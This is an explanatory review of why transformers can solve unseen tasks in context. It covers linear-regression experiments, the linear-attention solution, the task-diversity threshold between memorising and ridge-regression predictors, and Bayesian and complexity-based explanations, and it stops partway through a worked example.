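# Why transformers trained on some tasks can solve unseen tasks in context

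## What it means for a transformer to solve an unseen task in context

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as words or numbers, and predicts what comes next. Most large language models are transformers. A network normally acquires its abilities through training, which adjusts its weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In-context learning is the ability of a trained transformer to adapt to a task from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Tom Brown and colleagues drew wide attention to this ability in 2020 with the language model GPT-3.

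*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates solving a task in context with translation. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model continues with "dog", even though the prompt doesn't state the task. The model's weights don't change, whereas a conventional learning program would treat the two complete pairs as training data and adjust its parameters to fit them. The next prompt can contain a quite different task.

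The prompt has the form (x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_query). A single rule, the task, maps each x to its y, and the model has to produce the output that rule gives for x_query. Garg and colleagues say a model can learn a family of tasks in context if its average error over random prompts stays below a chosen level. This average depends on the distributions of tasks and inputs, so the claim that a model "can learn linear functions in context" is incomplete without both.

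The translation example also shows why the subject is contentious. A language model's training data contain a lot of French and English, so the model may have learned nothing new from the two pairs and only used them to identify which of its existing skills to apply. It is hard to tell whether this happened in a model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data.

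### Linear regression as the standard test bed

Garg and colleagues got around this by training small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks. Each task was a linear function y = w·x in 20 dimensions, defined by a task vector w. For every training prompt, they drew a new w and new inputs from a Gaussian distribution, computed the outputs, and trained the network to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it. The network had 9.5 million parameters and was trained on no text. With 64 prompts in each of 500,000 steps, training covered 32 million task vectors. Because w changed from prompt to prompt, storing a single linear function in the weights would not have helped, and the network could reach a low error only by using the examples in the prompt.

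On newly drawn task vectors, the trained network had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares, the textbook method, reaches zero error at 20 examples, since 20 noiseless equations determine 20 unknowns. Garg and colleagues showed that the network could not have reached this accuracy by retrieving a single task vector from its training, because even the best of the 32 million would have given an error of about 0.2. When they restricted training to 10,000 distinct vectors, the best one would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the network's error stayed near that of the unrestricted model.

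Researchers have since usually studied the question in this setting. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using it. Experimenters can feasibly do two things here that they can't do with language: set the number of training tasks exactly, and calculate the best possible predictor, both for the training tasks and for the wider distribution of tasks the model is meant to solve. They can then compare the trained network with each predictor.

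Regression prompts differ considerably from ordinary text. Every prompt has the same format and contains exactly one task, whereas ordinary text, as Raventós and colleagues point out, contains very few examples laid out this way. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues that learning from input-output examples is only one kind of in-context learning, which also includes instruction following and role playing. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models do anything like what their small networks did. Regression experiments can show what transformer training can produce, but they do not establish what happens inside a chatbot.

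### How a single layer of attention can do it

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. For each pair of positions, the layer computes a score from the product of their (transformed) contents, then adds up the contents in proportion to the scores. Standard attention first applies softmax, which makes the scores positive and sum to one, but linear attention omits that step. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) use linear attention in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* and also leave out the fully connected layers of a real transformer, which makes the model simple enough to work through by hand.

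Write each example as a column (xᵢ, yᵢ), add a last column (x_query, 0), and read the prediction from the place where the 0 stood. Many of the layer's weights turn out to have no effect on that one entry. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, gives the prediction in a simplified form:

ŷ = x_query · Γ · (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

Here Γ is a square matrix made up of trained weights. Since yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the average (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ equals (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ multiplied by the task vector w. With enough examples, (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ comes close to Λ, the covariance matrix of the inputs, so the average is close to Λw. If Γ is the inverse of Λ, it cancels Λ and the prediction is close to w·x_query, the right answer. This Γ depends only on the covariance of the inputs, which is the same for all prompts, so the information about w comes entirely from the examples.

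Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training leads to this solution, assuming unlimited Gaussian task vectors, a suitable starting point, and gradient descent in infinitely small steps. With N examples in each training prompt, Γ ends up as the inverse of (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N)I, where tr(Λ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ and I is the identity matrix. The extra terms vanish as N grows. The solution can also be read in terms of gradient descent, because one step on the prompt's examples, starting from w = 0, produces a multiple of (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reported experiments in which a trained linear-attention layer almost perfectly matched one such step.

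The formula also has limits. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed that on a nonlinear task the layer gives approximately the best linear fit, which can be useless. For example, if the output is a weighted sum of the squares of centred Gaussian inputs, the best linear fit is zero everywhere. Changing the inputs also causes errors, even on a linear task. If every input doubles in size, Λ becomes four times as large while Γ stays the same, so the predictions are four times too large. Real transformers stack many layers and tolerate such changes better, but the one-layer case shows that a model with fixed weights can solve a task absent from training.

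### Three senses of "unseen"

Researchers use "unseen task" for at least three situations, and a model may succeed in one and fail in another.

In the mildest case, the unseen task is a new draw from the training distribution. Garg and colleagues tested their network on task vectors from the same Gaussian as the training vectors. This case also includes the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, who trained on a finite list of vectors drawn once from a Gaussian and tested on new vectors from that Gaussian. Strictly speaking, their test tasks lie outside the pretraining task distribution, which consists of the list, but they differ from the listed tasks only in not being on it.

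A harder case is a task from the same family but outside the region covered in training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a network on linear functions whose weight vectors came only from a cap on the surface of a sphere. They then tested it on functions with vectors from the rest of the sphere, which pointed in directions missing from training.

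The most demanding case is a task from a different family from the training tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on linear functions and tested it on quadratic functions and small neural networks (*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*). With enough examples, its answers resembled those of a linear model fitted to the prompt.

Many apparent contradictions come from confusing new instances of a known kind of task with new kinds of task. Raventós and colleagues conclude that transformers trained on enough tasks can solve "fundamentally new" ones. Wang and colleagues trained on up to 1,000,000 linear task vectors, far more than the number at which Raventós and colleagues had seen success, found no improvement on the other families, and wrote that their work refutes the earlier finding. This evidence does not refute it, because Raventós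 and colleagues tested whether training on many linear tasks prepares a network for another linear task, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it prepares a network for a quadratic one. Wang and colleagues themselves say elsewhere in the paper that they do not dispute generalisation to new instances of a known kind of task.

Results are mixed when training leaves out a region of tasks. In the noiseless 10-dimensional experiments of Goddard and colleagues, networks trained on tasks from a spherical cap reaching about 120° or more from its centre did well on the entire sphere, while networks trained on smaller caps did well only inside them. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves for linear attention that a model can handle tasks that never appear in training if they lie in the span of the training task vectors, meaning they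 can be built by scaling and adding those vectors. For tasks outside the span, the error grows with their angle from it.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. A Gaussian gives some density to every vector, so formally no linear task is outside its support, but a vector three times the usual length practically never occurs in 20 dimensions. When Garg and colleagues tripled the length of their test vectors, the error at 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.0278. Families can also overlap. They trained a network on functions computed by small neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and found that it could also learn linear functions in context, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. The training family already includes linear functions, because two ReLU units can compute one using ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

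Papers also differ in what they call a "task". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, use the word for the whole set of functions φ·sin(x), for every value of φ, which most of the regression literature would call a family. They call generalisation to a new value of φ "intra-task", and generalisation from single sine functions to sums of two "inter-problem". In an intermediate case, training includes one kind of sum and the test uses others. Their transformers handled new values of φ and the intermediate case, but failed on most sums when training had included none.

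### Two meanings of task diversity

"Task diversity" also has more than one meaning. For Raventós and colleagues, it is the number of distinct tasks in training. For Goddard and colleagues, it is mainly how different the tasks are from one another, which they control through the size of the cap. By this second measure, eight task vectors pointing in very different directions are more diverse than a thousand in a narrow cap. Goddard and colleagues varied the number of tasks and their spread separately across 480 trained models and found that both mattered. Some models failed on all new tasks, some succeeded only inside the cap, and some succeeded everywhere.

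Others use "task diversity" to mean mixing different families of tasks, which is an extreme form of spread. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) uses the phrase this way and reports an effect on training speed. A transformer trained on one word-selection task made no progress for over 180,000 steps, but mixing in an easier version of the task cut the delay to 3,200 steps. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) that greater diversity can help or harm, depending on how well the training tasks match the test tasks. A claim that diversity helps therefore needs to specify the kind of diversity and the test tasks.

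### Two ideal predictors, and a puzzle

Suppose a transformer is trained on a finite list of linear tasks w₁, …, w_M, each used equally often, and the outputs have Gaussian noise with variance σ². Two predictors serve as reference points, which Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call the memorising and the generalising predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*.

The memorising predictor is the best choice for someone who knows the list and assumes that the new task is on it. For each listed task, add up its squared errors on the examples in the prompt:

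Eᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²

The estimate of the task vector is then an average of the listed vectors, weighted by how likely each makes the observed outputs:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−Eₖ/2σ²)

The generalising predictor is the best choice for someone who assumes only that the task comes from the true task distribution. If that is a standard Gaussian, the best estimate minimises Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²|w|², a compromise between fitting the examples and keeping w short. Setting the derivative to zero gives ridge regression:

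ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs and y is the column of their outputs. Ridge regression computes its correction from the inputs in each prompt, whereas one-layer linear attention applies the same matrix Γ to every prompt.

Suppose the training tasks are (1,0) and (0,1), and the noise variance is 0.25. The new task is (1,1), and the prompt contains two examples, input (1,0) with output 1 and input (0,1) with output 1. The query is (1,1), so the true answer is 2.

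Task (1,0) fits the first example exactly and misses the second by 1. Task (0,1) does the opposite. Both have a squared error of 1, so the memorising predictor weights them equally, estimates (0.5, 0.5) and answers 1. For ridge regression, XᵀX is the identity matrix and Xᵀy is (1,1), so the estimate is (1,1)/1.25 = (0.8, 0.8) and the answer is 1.6.

More evidence widens the gap between the two predictions. If each example appears ten times, ridge regression estimates about 0.98 for each coordinate and predicts 1.95. The memorising predictor still predicts 1, and no set of examples could correct it. Its weights always sum to one, so its estimate lies on the line between (1,0) and (0,1), and every point on that line gives 1 for this query.

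On a training task, the memorising predictor is instead more accurate than ridge regression. If the task is (1,0), the same two inputs have outputs 1 and 0, and the true answer for the query (1,0) is 1. The memorising predictor gives the correct task a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) and predicts about 0.98, while ridge regression predicts 0.8.

Every training case is like this last one. The training loss is the average squared error on listed tasks, and the memorising predictor is constructed to make that average as low as possible. Raventós and colleagues therefore note that a transformer that minimises this loss will behave like the memorising predictor. Yet they found that transformers trained on a long enough list come close to ridge regression instead, even though this gives them a higher training loss than the memorising predictor.

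The main experiment of Garg and colleagues used an endless supply of new task vectors, so the training distribution matched the true one and there is nothing to explain. For networks trained on a finite list of tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a network would learn a rule that does worse on those tasks than it could, and why, of all the rules that fit them imperfectly, it learns the one suited to the true distribution. Another question is why some networks learn that rule and then lose it as training continues. Success on tasks outside the trained region is even harder to explain. An ideal predictor that assumes every task comes from a cap of the sphere would give no weight to vectors outside it, yet Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on large enough caps do better than this predictor on tasks from the far side of the sphere.

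## The view that the model recognises tasks it was trained on

One explanation of in-context learning, suggested earlier by the translation prompt, is that the model has a stock of tasks from its training and the examples only narrow down which of them the prompt calls for. Researchers usually state this idea in terms of Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities using evidence. Training gives each task a prior probability, its probability before the first example, and the examples turn this into a posterior probability. The memorising predictor does exactly this for a finite list of linear tasks.

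### How ordinary text could teach a model to infer tasks

Ordinary text contains few prompts made of worked examples, so this view needs an explanation of how models learn to infer a task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces the ability to the coherence of documents. A short Wikipedia biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict its later words well, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of document it is, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call a concept. The same inference can help a model continue a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 completes with "Polish".

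In their mathematical model, each concept θ is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a word from each. Every training document uses one concept, drawn from a prior p(θ). A language model that fits this distribution perfectly makes its predictions by averaging over the concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ

If the posterior p(θ | prompt) concentrates on one concept, the average reduces to that concept's prediction. The network doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the process as amortised inference, meaning that the network learns the inference rule once, during training, and reuses it for every later prompt.

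Joining examples in a prompt produces sequences that are rare in the training text, which could lead the model to infer the wrong concept. In real biographies, for instance, a new name rarely follows straight after a nationality, as "Mahatma Gandhi" follows "German" in the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples goes to infinity if, for every rival concept, the information each example provides about the concept outweighs the error each join can introduce. Longer examples help because each provides more information but still adds only one join.

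They also trained networks on a synthetic dataset with five concepts and about ten million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy when given 64 examples of ten tokens each. Extra examples did not help when they trained a 4-layer transformer on a single concept, or when the training text consisted of random transitions between tokens. A mixture of concepts therefore seems to matter, as the account predicts.

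Another of their results fits less well. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, reached 96% on the same prompts, although it was slightly worse than the 12-layer transformer at predicting held-out training text (a loss of 1.35 against 1.33). The LSTM should not have had such an advantage if in-context learning depended only on how well a network fits its training distribution. Prompts are improbable sequences in that distribution, so the training loss is a poor guide to how a network will respond to them.

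### Why a few examples can be enough

Let t* be the task behind a prompt and t a rival, with prior probabilities π(t*) and π(t). If the examples are independent once the task is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the rival:

p(t | prompt) / p(t* | prompt) = [π(t) / π(t*)] · Πⱼ [p(exampleⱼ | t) / p(exampleⱼ | t*)]

Each example multiplies the odds by one ratio. On a logarithmic scale the ratios add up, and their average approaches −KL(t*‖t). KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average amount by which an example's log probability under t* exceeds its log probability under t. It is positive whenever the two tasks generate examples with different distributions. After n examples the odds are therefore roughly

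[π(t) / π(t*)] · exp(−n · KL(t*‖t))

The error in the predicted probability of an output is at most the total posterior probability of the wrong tasks, so the error also falls exponentially.

For two linear tasks with standard Gaussian inputs, the divergence is |w − w′|²/2σ². The tasks (1,0) and (0,1) from the earlier worked example, with noise variance 0.25, have a divergence of 4. If they are equally common in training, the odds of the wrong task after five examples are typically around e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion. Even if the wrong task had been a million times more common, four examples would on average be enough to favour the right one, because they shift the log odds by 16 and the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8.

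The rival task that is hardest to tell apart from t* determines how fast the error falls as examples are added. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) proved in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that with a finite set of tasks, the error of the ideal predictor eventually stays below βe^(−αN), where N is the number of examples, α is half the smallest divergence between t* and any rival, and β accounts for the prior. They illustrate α with the pairs "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris", which fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", and the pairs "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul", which rule out "name the capital".

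They also gave language models a country and asked for an associated sport. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered 20% of the questions correctly when given eight examples that several rules could explain, and 60% when given eight that pointed to one rule. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for recognition in particular, since ambiguous examples would also mislead a model learning the rule from scratch.

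Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, removed the unrealistic requirement of infinitely many examples. They proved that, for any mixture of tasks that meets their conditions, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the accuracy demanded, even if training has fitted the mixture imperfectly. Their conditions are quite strict. Every token must have a probability of at least some constant c₂ in every context, and the lemma behind the result requires a divergence between tasks of more than 8·log(1/c₂). One token can contribute at most log(1/c₂) to this divergence, so each example must be more than eight tokens long, and usually much longer, which rules out short examples such as "chat → cat".

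The lemma still holds for prompts with randomly flipped labels, because the inputs alone can reveal the task. Wies and colleagues connect this with a 2022 experiment by Sewon Min and colleagues, in which random labels barely reduced language models' accuracy. They conclude that, in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

The exponential rate depends on the tasks being clearly separate. If they form a continuum, as linear functions do, some other tasks are so close to t* that their divergence from it is almost zero, and a few examples cannot rule them out. In ridge regression, the squared error of the estimated task vector falls at a rate of only about 1/n.

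### Why a task with zero prior probability stays out of reach

The prior of the correct task, π(t*), appears in the denominator of the odds. Enough examples can make up for any nonzero prior, however small, but a task with zero prior has zero posterior after any number of examples. The theorems exclude this case. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the trained family, and Wies and colleagues assume that every task has at least some minimum prior probability. They leave tasks outside the training distribution as an open question.

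Extra examples still change the prediction for an unseen task, because they concentrate the posterior on the trained task with the smallest divergence from it. For linear tasks with standard Gaussian inputs, this is the trained task whose weight vector is nearest to the new task's. The memorising predictor therefore gives a confident answer to a similar but different problem. Training on more tasks brings the nearest vector closer, but in many dimensions it takes an enormous number of tasks to bring it close enough.

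Xie and colleagues tested this limit once, and the result was consistent with it. They gave a 4-layer transformer prompts from five new, randomly generated concepts, and it failed to learn them in context. However, the model had seen only five concepts in training, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained on thousands would also fail.

### Increasing the number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, M, in their regression experiment. The tasks had 8 dimensions, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. For each M, they trained a new transformer on a fixed list of M Gaussian task vectors, with fresh inputs and noise in every prompt. Their base model had 8 layers and 128-dimensional embeddings (the vectors that represent each item). They trained it on 256 prompts in each of 500,000 steps, or 128 million in all. This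 total stayed the same as M grew, so a larger M meant fewer prompts per task.

They measured the transformer's error on listed tasks and on new draws from the Gaussian. They also measured the average squared difference between its predictions and those of each ideal predictor. This comparison matters because two methods can have similar errors and still give different answers.

With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer behaved as the recognition account predicts. Its error on those tasks was close to the memorising predictor's, which is the lowest possible, and on new tasks it did much worse than ridge regression. With more training tasks, its predictions became less like the memorising predictor's and more like ridge regression's on both kinds of task. It became much more accurate than the memorising predictor on new tasks and less accurate than it on the training tasks.

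| Tasks in training | Prompts per task | Behaviour on new tasks | Effect of more prompts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁵ (32) | 4 million | Like the memorising predictor | Closer to the memorising predictor |
| 2¹⁰ (1,024) | 125,000 | Better than the memorising predictor, worse than ridge regression | Closer to the memorising predictor |
| 2¹⁵ (32,768) | about 3,900 | Close to ridge regression | Closer to ridge regression |

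A new vector may lie near a training vector by chance, so Raventós and colleagues also tested the transformers on vectors partway between two training vectors, rescaled to a typical length. The midpoint is usually far from every vector on the training list. At the midpoint, a transformer trained on 2⁵ tasks failed as the memorising predictor did, but one trained on 2¹⁵ tasks did as well as ridge regression. The memorising predictor performed poorly there for all three list lengths tested, including 2¹⁵, so a denser list cannot explain the transformer's success.

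### Why more data per task can have opposite effects

Raventós and colleagues tested whether a model recognises a list of training tasks better when it sees each task more often. They kept the lists fixed and raised the number of prompts per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. With lists shorter than about 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the base model towards the memorising predictor, as one would expect, but with lists of 2¹⁵ tasks or more, it moved the model closer to ridge regression. They call the crossing point, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the task diversity threshold. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

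The learning curves help explain the two directions. Raventós and colleagues followed a smaller model, with 4 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings, whose threshold was near 2¹¹·⁵, or about 2,900 tasks. Below the threshold, the model first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it towards the memorising predictor as it trained on more data. Above the threshold, it kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. Its learning curve was then very similar to that of a model with an unlimited supply of tasks, which approximates ridge regression more accurately as it trains on more data.

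Raventós and colleagues tested whether models above the threshold would also move away from ridge regression again if trained for longer. They trained the small models on eight times as much data, and the threshold stayed the same. With up to 2¹⁰ training tasks, the training time at which a model agreed most closely with ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks only about doubled it. With more tasks than that, the distance to ridge regression was still falling after 2 million steps.

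They also averaged the weights of a small model trained on a finite list of tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. For lists of about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged network had almost as low a training loss as the two originals. For shorter lists, its loss was much higher. This suggests that training on a long list and training on unlimited tasks lead to similar solutions. Far longer training might still change this result, especially as the learning rate in these runs fell to zero by the end. The sharp "phase transition" that Raventós and colleagues describe is an extrapolation to infinitely many prompts per task. With any finite amount of data, the change from one predictor to the other is gradual.

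*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) found the same division using their set-up. With 2⁸ tasks, the transformer's predictions agreed with ridge regression at every prompt length at one stage of training, then drifted to between those of the two ideal predictors. With 2¹² to 2²⁰ tasks, its predictions came to agree with ridge regression and stayed that way. The drift at intermediate numbers of tasks also occurred with other model sizes and learning rates.

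### What raises or lowers the threshold

Weight decay is a training method that pulls the weights towards zero. As Raventós and colleagues increased its strength a thousandfold, the threshold fell consistently, but models above the threshold matched ridge regression less closely. Because the threshold exists even without explicit weight decay, they suggested that ordinary training has a similar built-in effect.

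Larger models needed more tasks before they generalised, up to a point. Adding layers to the small model or widening its embeddings raised this threshold. The base model has about eight times as many weights as the small one, and its threshold was also about eight times as high. Widening the base model, however, did not raise its threshold. This does not fit the explanation that the other results might suggest, which is that a transformer recognises tasks until its memory is full and only then uses a general rule.

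The results for dimension also count against a simple memory limit. Raventós and colleagues used a larger, 12-layer model, kept the signal-to-noise ratio fixed, and found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. The threshold doubled each time the dimension doubled. If storage were the only limit, it should have halved, because a vector with twice as many dimensions takes up twice as much space.

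Doubling is still much slower growth than the memorising predictor needs. Its list has to cover a substantial part of the space of tasks, which grows exponentially with dimension. At 2²⁰ tasks, the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as the dimension rose, while the transformer stayed about as close to it as before.

### The reply that the model has a wider prior

A defender of the Bayesian account can accept all of these measurements, because ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior. A transformer above the threshold can therefore still count as Bayesian, with a wider prior than its training tasks strictly justify. Whether this defence works depends on where the wider prior comes from.

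Perhaps the network stores its training tasks imprecisely, so that each one covers a small region of the space instead of a point. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each task vector with a Gaussian cloud and tuning the clouds' width to minimise error on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer still did better than this blurred version of the memorising predictor. They tried only round clouds centred on the original vectors, so other kinds of blurring remain possible. If the centres could also shrink towards zero, the clouds could merge into a single standard Gaussian and reproduce ridge regression exactly. But the prior would then contain no information about the individual tasks, so it would make little sense to say that the model recognises them.

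A better version of the reply is that the network treats the listed tasks as a sample and infers the distribution they came from. An experiment by Raventós and colleagues supports this. They repeated their earlier test with task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and above it the models approached the performance of a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. Transformers therefore do not seem to always use a fixed Gaussian as the wider prior.

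Yet a Bayesian who was unsure whether the tasks came from a list or from a continuous distribution should move towards the memorising predictor as the data increases, whereas the transformers moved towards ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ tasks, each vector came up about 3,900 times during training, which is strong evidence for a list, and doubling the data makes it stronger. The drift at intermediate numbers of tasks is also hard to reconcile with this version of the view, because the model's effective prior changes during training while the distribution of the training tasks stays the same.

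The wider prior can therefore fairly be called a redescription of the behaviour, unless something other than the behaviour determines which prior a network will have. The original account met this condition by equating the prior with the pretraining distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* still equates the two, and concludes that in-context learning inherits the assumptions of the pretraining mixture. That claim is testable, and it is wrong above the threshold if the mixture means the actual list of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues try to explain what determines the prior by weighing each predictor's loss against its complexity, which makes the prior depend on what is easy for a network to learn.

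### Instructions that training never paired with the task

The problem of zero probability also arises when a familiar task comes with an unfamiliar instruction. Tong and colleagues give the example of an Indian English speaker who writes "revert" to mean "reply". A model may have seen many examples of drafting replies but have seen "revert" mainly in programming, where it means "undo". Tong and colleagues call an instruction i unsupported for the task t* if p(i | t*) = 0, which means that training never paired the two.

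Taken literally, Bayes' rule gives a poor result here. If the examples could also have come from the "undo" task, the instruction rules out the reply task for good, however many replies the prompt contains. If they could not, every task has probability zero and the rule gives no answer. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assigning the unfamiliar instruction a finite score. For each rival t, let c_t be the log of how much more strongly the instruction favours t than t*. The odds of the rival then become

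[π(t) / π(t*)] · exp(c_t) · Πⱼ [p(exampleⱼ | t) / p(exampleⱼ | t*)]

with a further fixed factor for the query. If the instruction appears once, or if the same one appears in front of every example, the factor exp(c_t) enters only once. The product over the examples still shrinks exponentially, at the same rate as before, so sufficiently many examples must outweigh the instruction. If each example adds 4 to the log odds on average, an instruction that counts 20 against the correct task costs about five extra examples. Counting a repeated instruction only once is a modelling decision. Tong and colleagues justify it on the ground that the copies all come from a single choice of wording and so carry no independent evidence.

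A prompt assembled from several sources may instead have a different unfamiliar instruction before every example. Each instruction adds its own term Ωₙ to the error bound, which becomes proportional to exp(−αN + Σ Ωₙ). Adding examples is guaranteed to help only if the average Ωₙ stays below α. Tong and colleagues prove that inference can actually fail without such a limit. With two possible tasks, if the instructions on average favour the wrong one by more than each example favours the right one, the posterior probability of the wrong task goes to 1 as the prompt grows. A fixed number of typing errors in an otherwise familiar instruction changes only the constant in the bound, whereas errors in a fixed proportion of the examples slow convergence and can prevent it.

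The proof assumes that c_t is finite and does not grow with the number of examples. Tong and colleagues point out that the exponential result follows from this assumption in a few lines. They support the assumption by noting that a transformer built from smooth operations gives a finite score to any instruction, familiar or not, and they extend the scores mathematically from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones. But training data cannot determine the score for a pairing that never occurred in it. They show that two smooth predictors can agree on every familiar instruction and differ by any amount on an unfamiliar one. Their bound for an actual model therefore includes an additional term, the gap between the model and the ideal predictor, and the theorem alone does not guarantee that this gap is small.

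They measured the gap in small transformers trained on three kinds of modular arithmetic. For instructions at a quarter of the typical distance between familiar instructions, the largest difference in predicted probability averaged 0.13 with one example and 0.10 with 64. At four times the typical distance, it averaged 0.53 with one example and 0.56 with 64. Extra examples therefore did little to close the gap for very unfamiliar instructions, and a bound with an error term above 0.5 is of little use for predicting the model's answer.

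Tong and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B on three-digit addition with misleading symbols. When every example used "×" for addition, the probabilities of the correct digits became steadier as the number of examples rose towards 50, but they kept fluctuating when the symbol varied between "×", "/" and "−". The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment used a single query, and nobody can confirm that Qwen's training data never paired these symbols with addition.

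Tong and colleagues keep the prior at exactly zero for tasks absent from training, and their only way around it is to break such a task into steps that the model has trained on. There is a reason to replace a zero with a finite number for unfamiliar instructions but not for unfamiliar tasks. An unfamiliar instruction leaves one number per rival task undetermined, and the model can still calculate how well each task fits the examples. For an unfamiliar task, a small positive prior would not be enough, because the model would also need a way to calculate what that task predicts. Ridge regression provides this for every linear task at once, without storing any of them.

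## The view that a general rule is cheaper to learn than many separate tasks

A program for ridge regression has the same length whether training includes ten linear tasks or ten million, but a program that recognises specific training tasks has to list them. Wurgaft and colleagues base an explanation on this difference. They model training as a trade-off between a predictor that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises, based on how well each fits the training data and how complex it is. The memorising predictor fits better, but its complexity grows with every extra task.

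The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best possible response to the data under limited resources. The approach takes its limits from earlier research, which found that neural networks learn less and less from each additional batch of data and tend to learn simple functions more readily than complex ones.

### From Bayes' rule to a formula

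Wurgaft and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare the two predictors given all the training data, whereas the recognition account uses it to compare tasks given a prompt. Let η be the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor. By Bayes' rule, η is the sum of two terms, one for how much better the memorising predictor explains the data and one for how plausible it was to begin with.

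For the first term, let ΔL be the average loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorising predictor. If the loss is a negative log probability, an ideal Bayesian learner adds ΔL to the log odds with every training sequence. A network uses its data less efficiently, and Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the network's loss after N training steps follows a power law, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α. The sum of A/n^α over N steps grows in proportion to N^(1−α), so they replace the actual amount of data with an effective amount, γN^(1−α).

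The second term uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out a computation. They give each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where the exponent β allows for the difference between the length of a program and the difficulty a transformer has in implementing it. Together the terms give

η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

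The weight of the memorising predictor is p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the predicted behaviour of the network is a weighted average:

prediction = p · (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) · (generalising prediction)

Wurgaft and colleagues fit three numbers to trained networks: α sets how fast extra training loses its value, β sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity, and γ sets how much the loss counts. One step of the derivation is imprecise because it treats γ as a constant. By definition, γ depends on a predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with the number of tasks.

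### A worked example

Suppose that α and β are ½, γ is 1, and ridge regression takes 3,000 bits of code. These values make the arithmetic easy and do not come from a fitted network. A task vector with 8 coordinates of 32 bits each adds 256 bits, so the memorising predictor for M tasks takes 3,000 + 256M bits. Its advantage in loss shrinks as M grows, because a longer list of Gaussian vectors approximates the Gaussian more closely.

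| Training tasks | Loss gap ΔL | Complexity penalty | η after 10,000 steps | η after 1,000,000 steps | Steps until η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 20 | +30 | +480 | about 1,700 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 93 | −68 | +157 | about 139,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 319 | −309 | −219 | about 10 million |

With 16 tasks, for example, the loss term after 10,000 steps is √10,000 × 0.5 = 50. Subtracting the penalty of 20 gives η = +30, so the network memorises.

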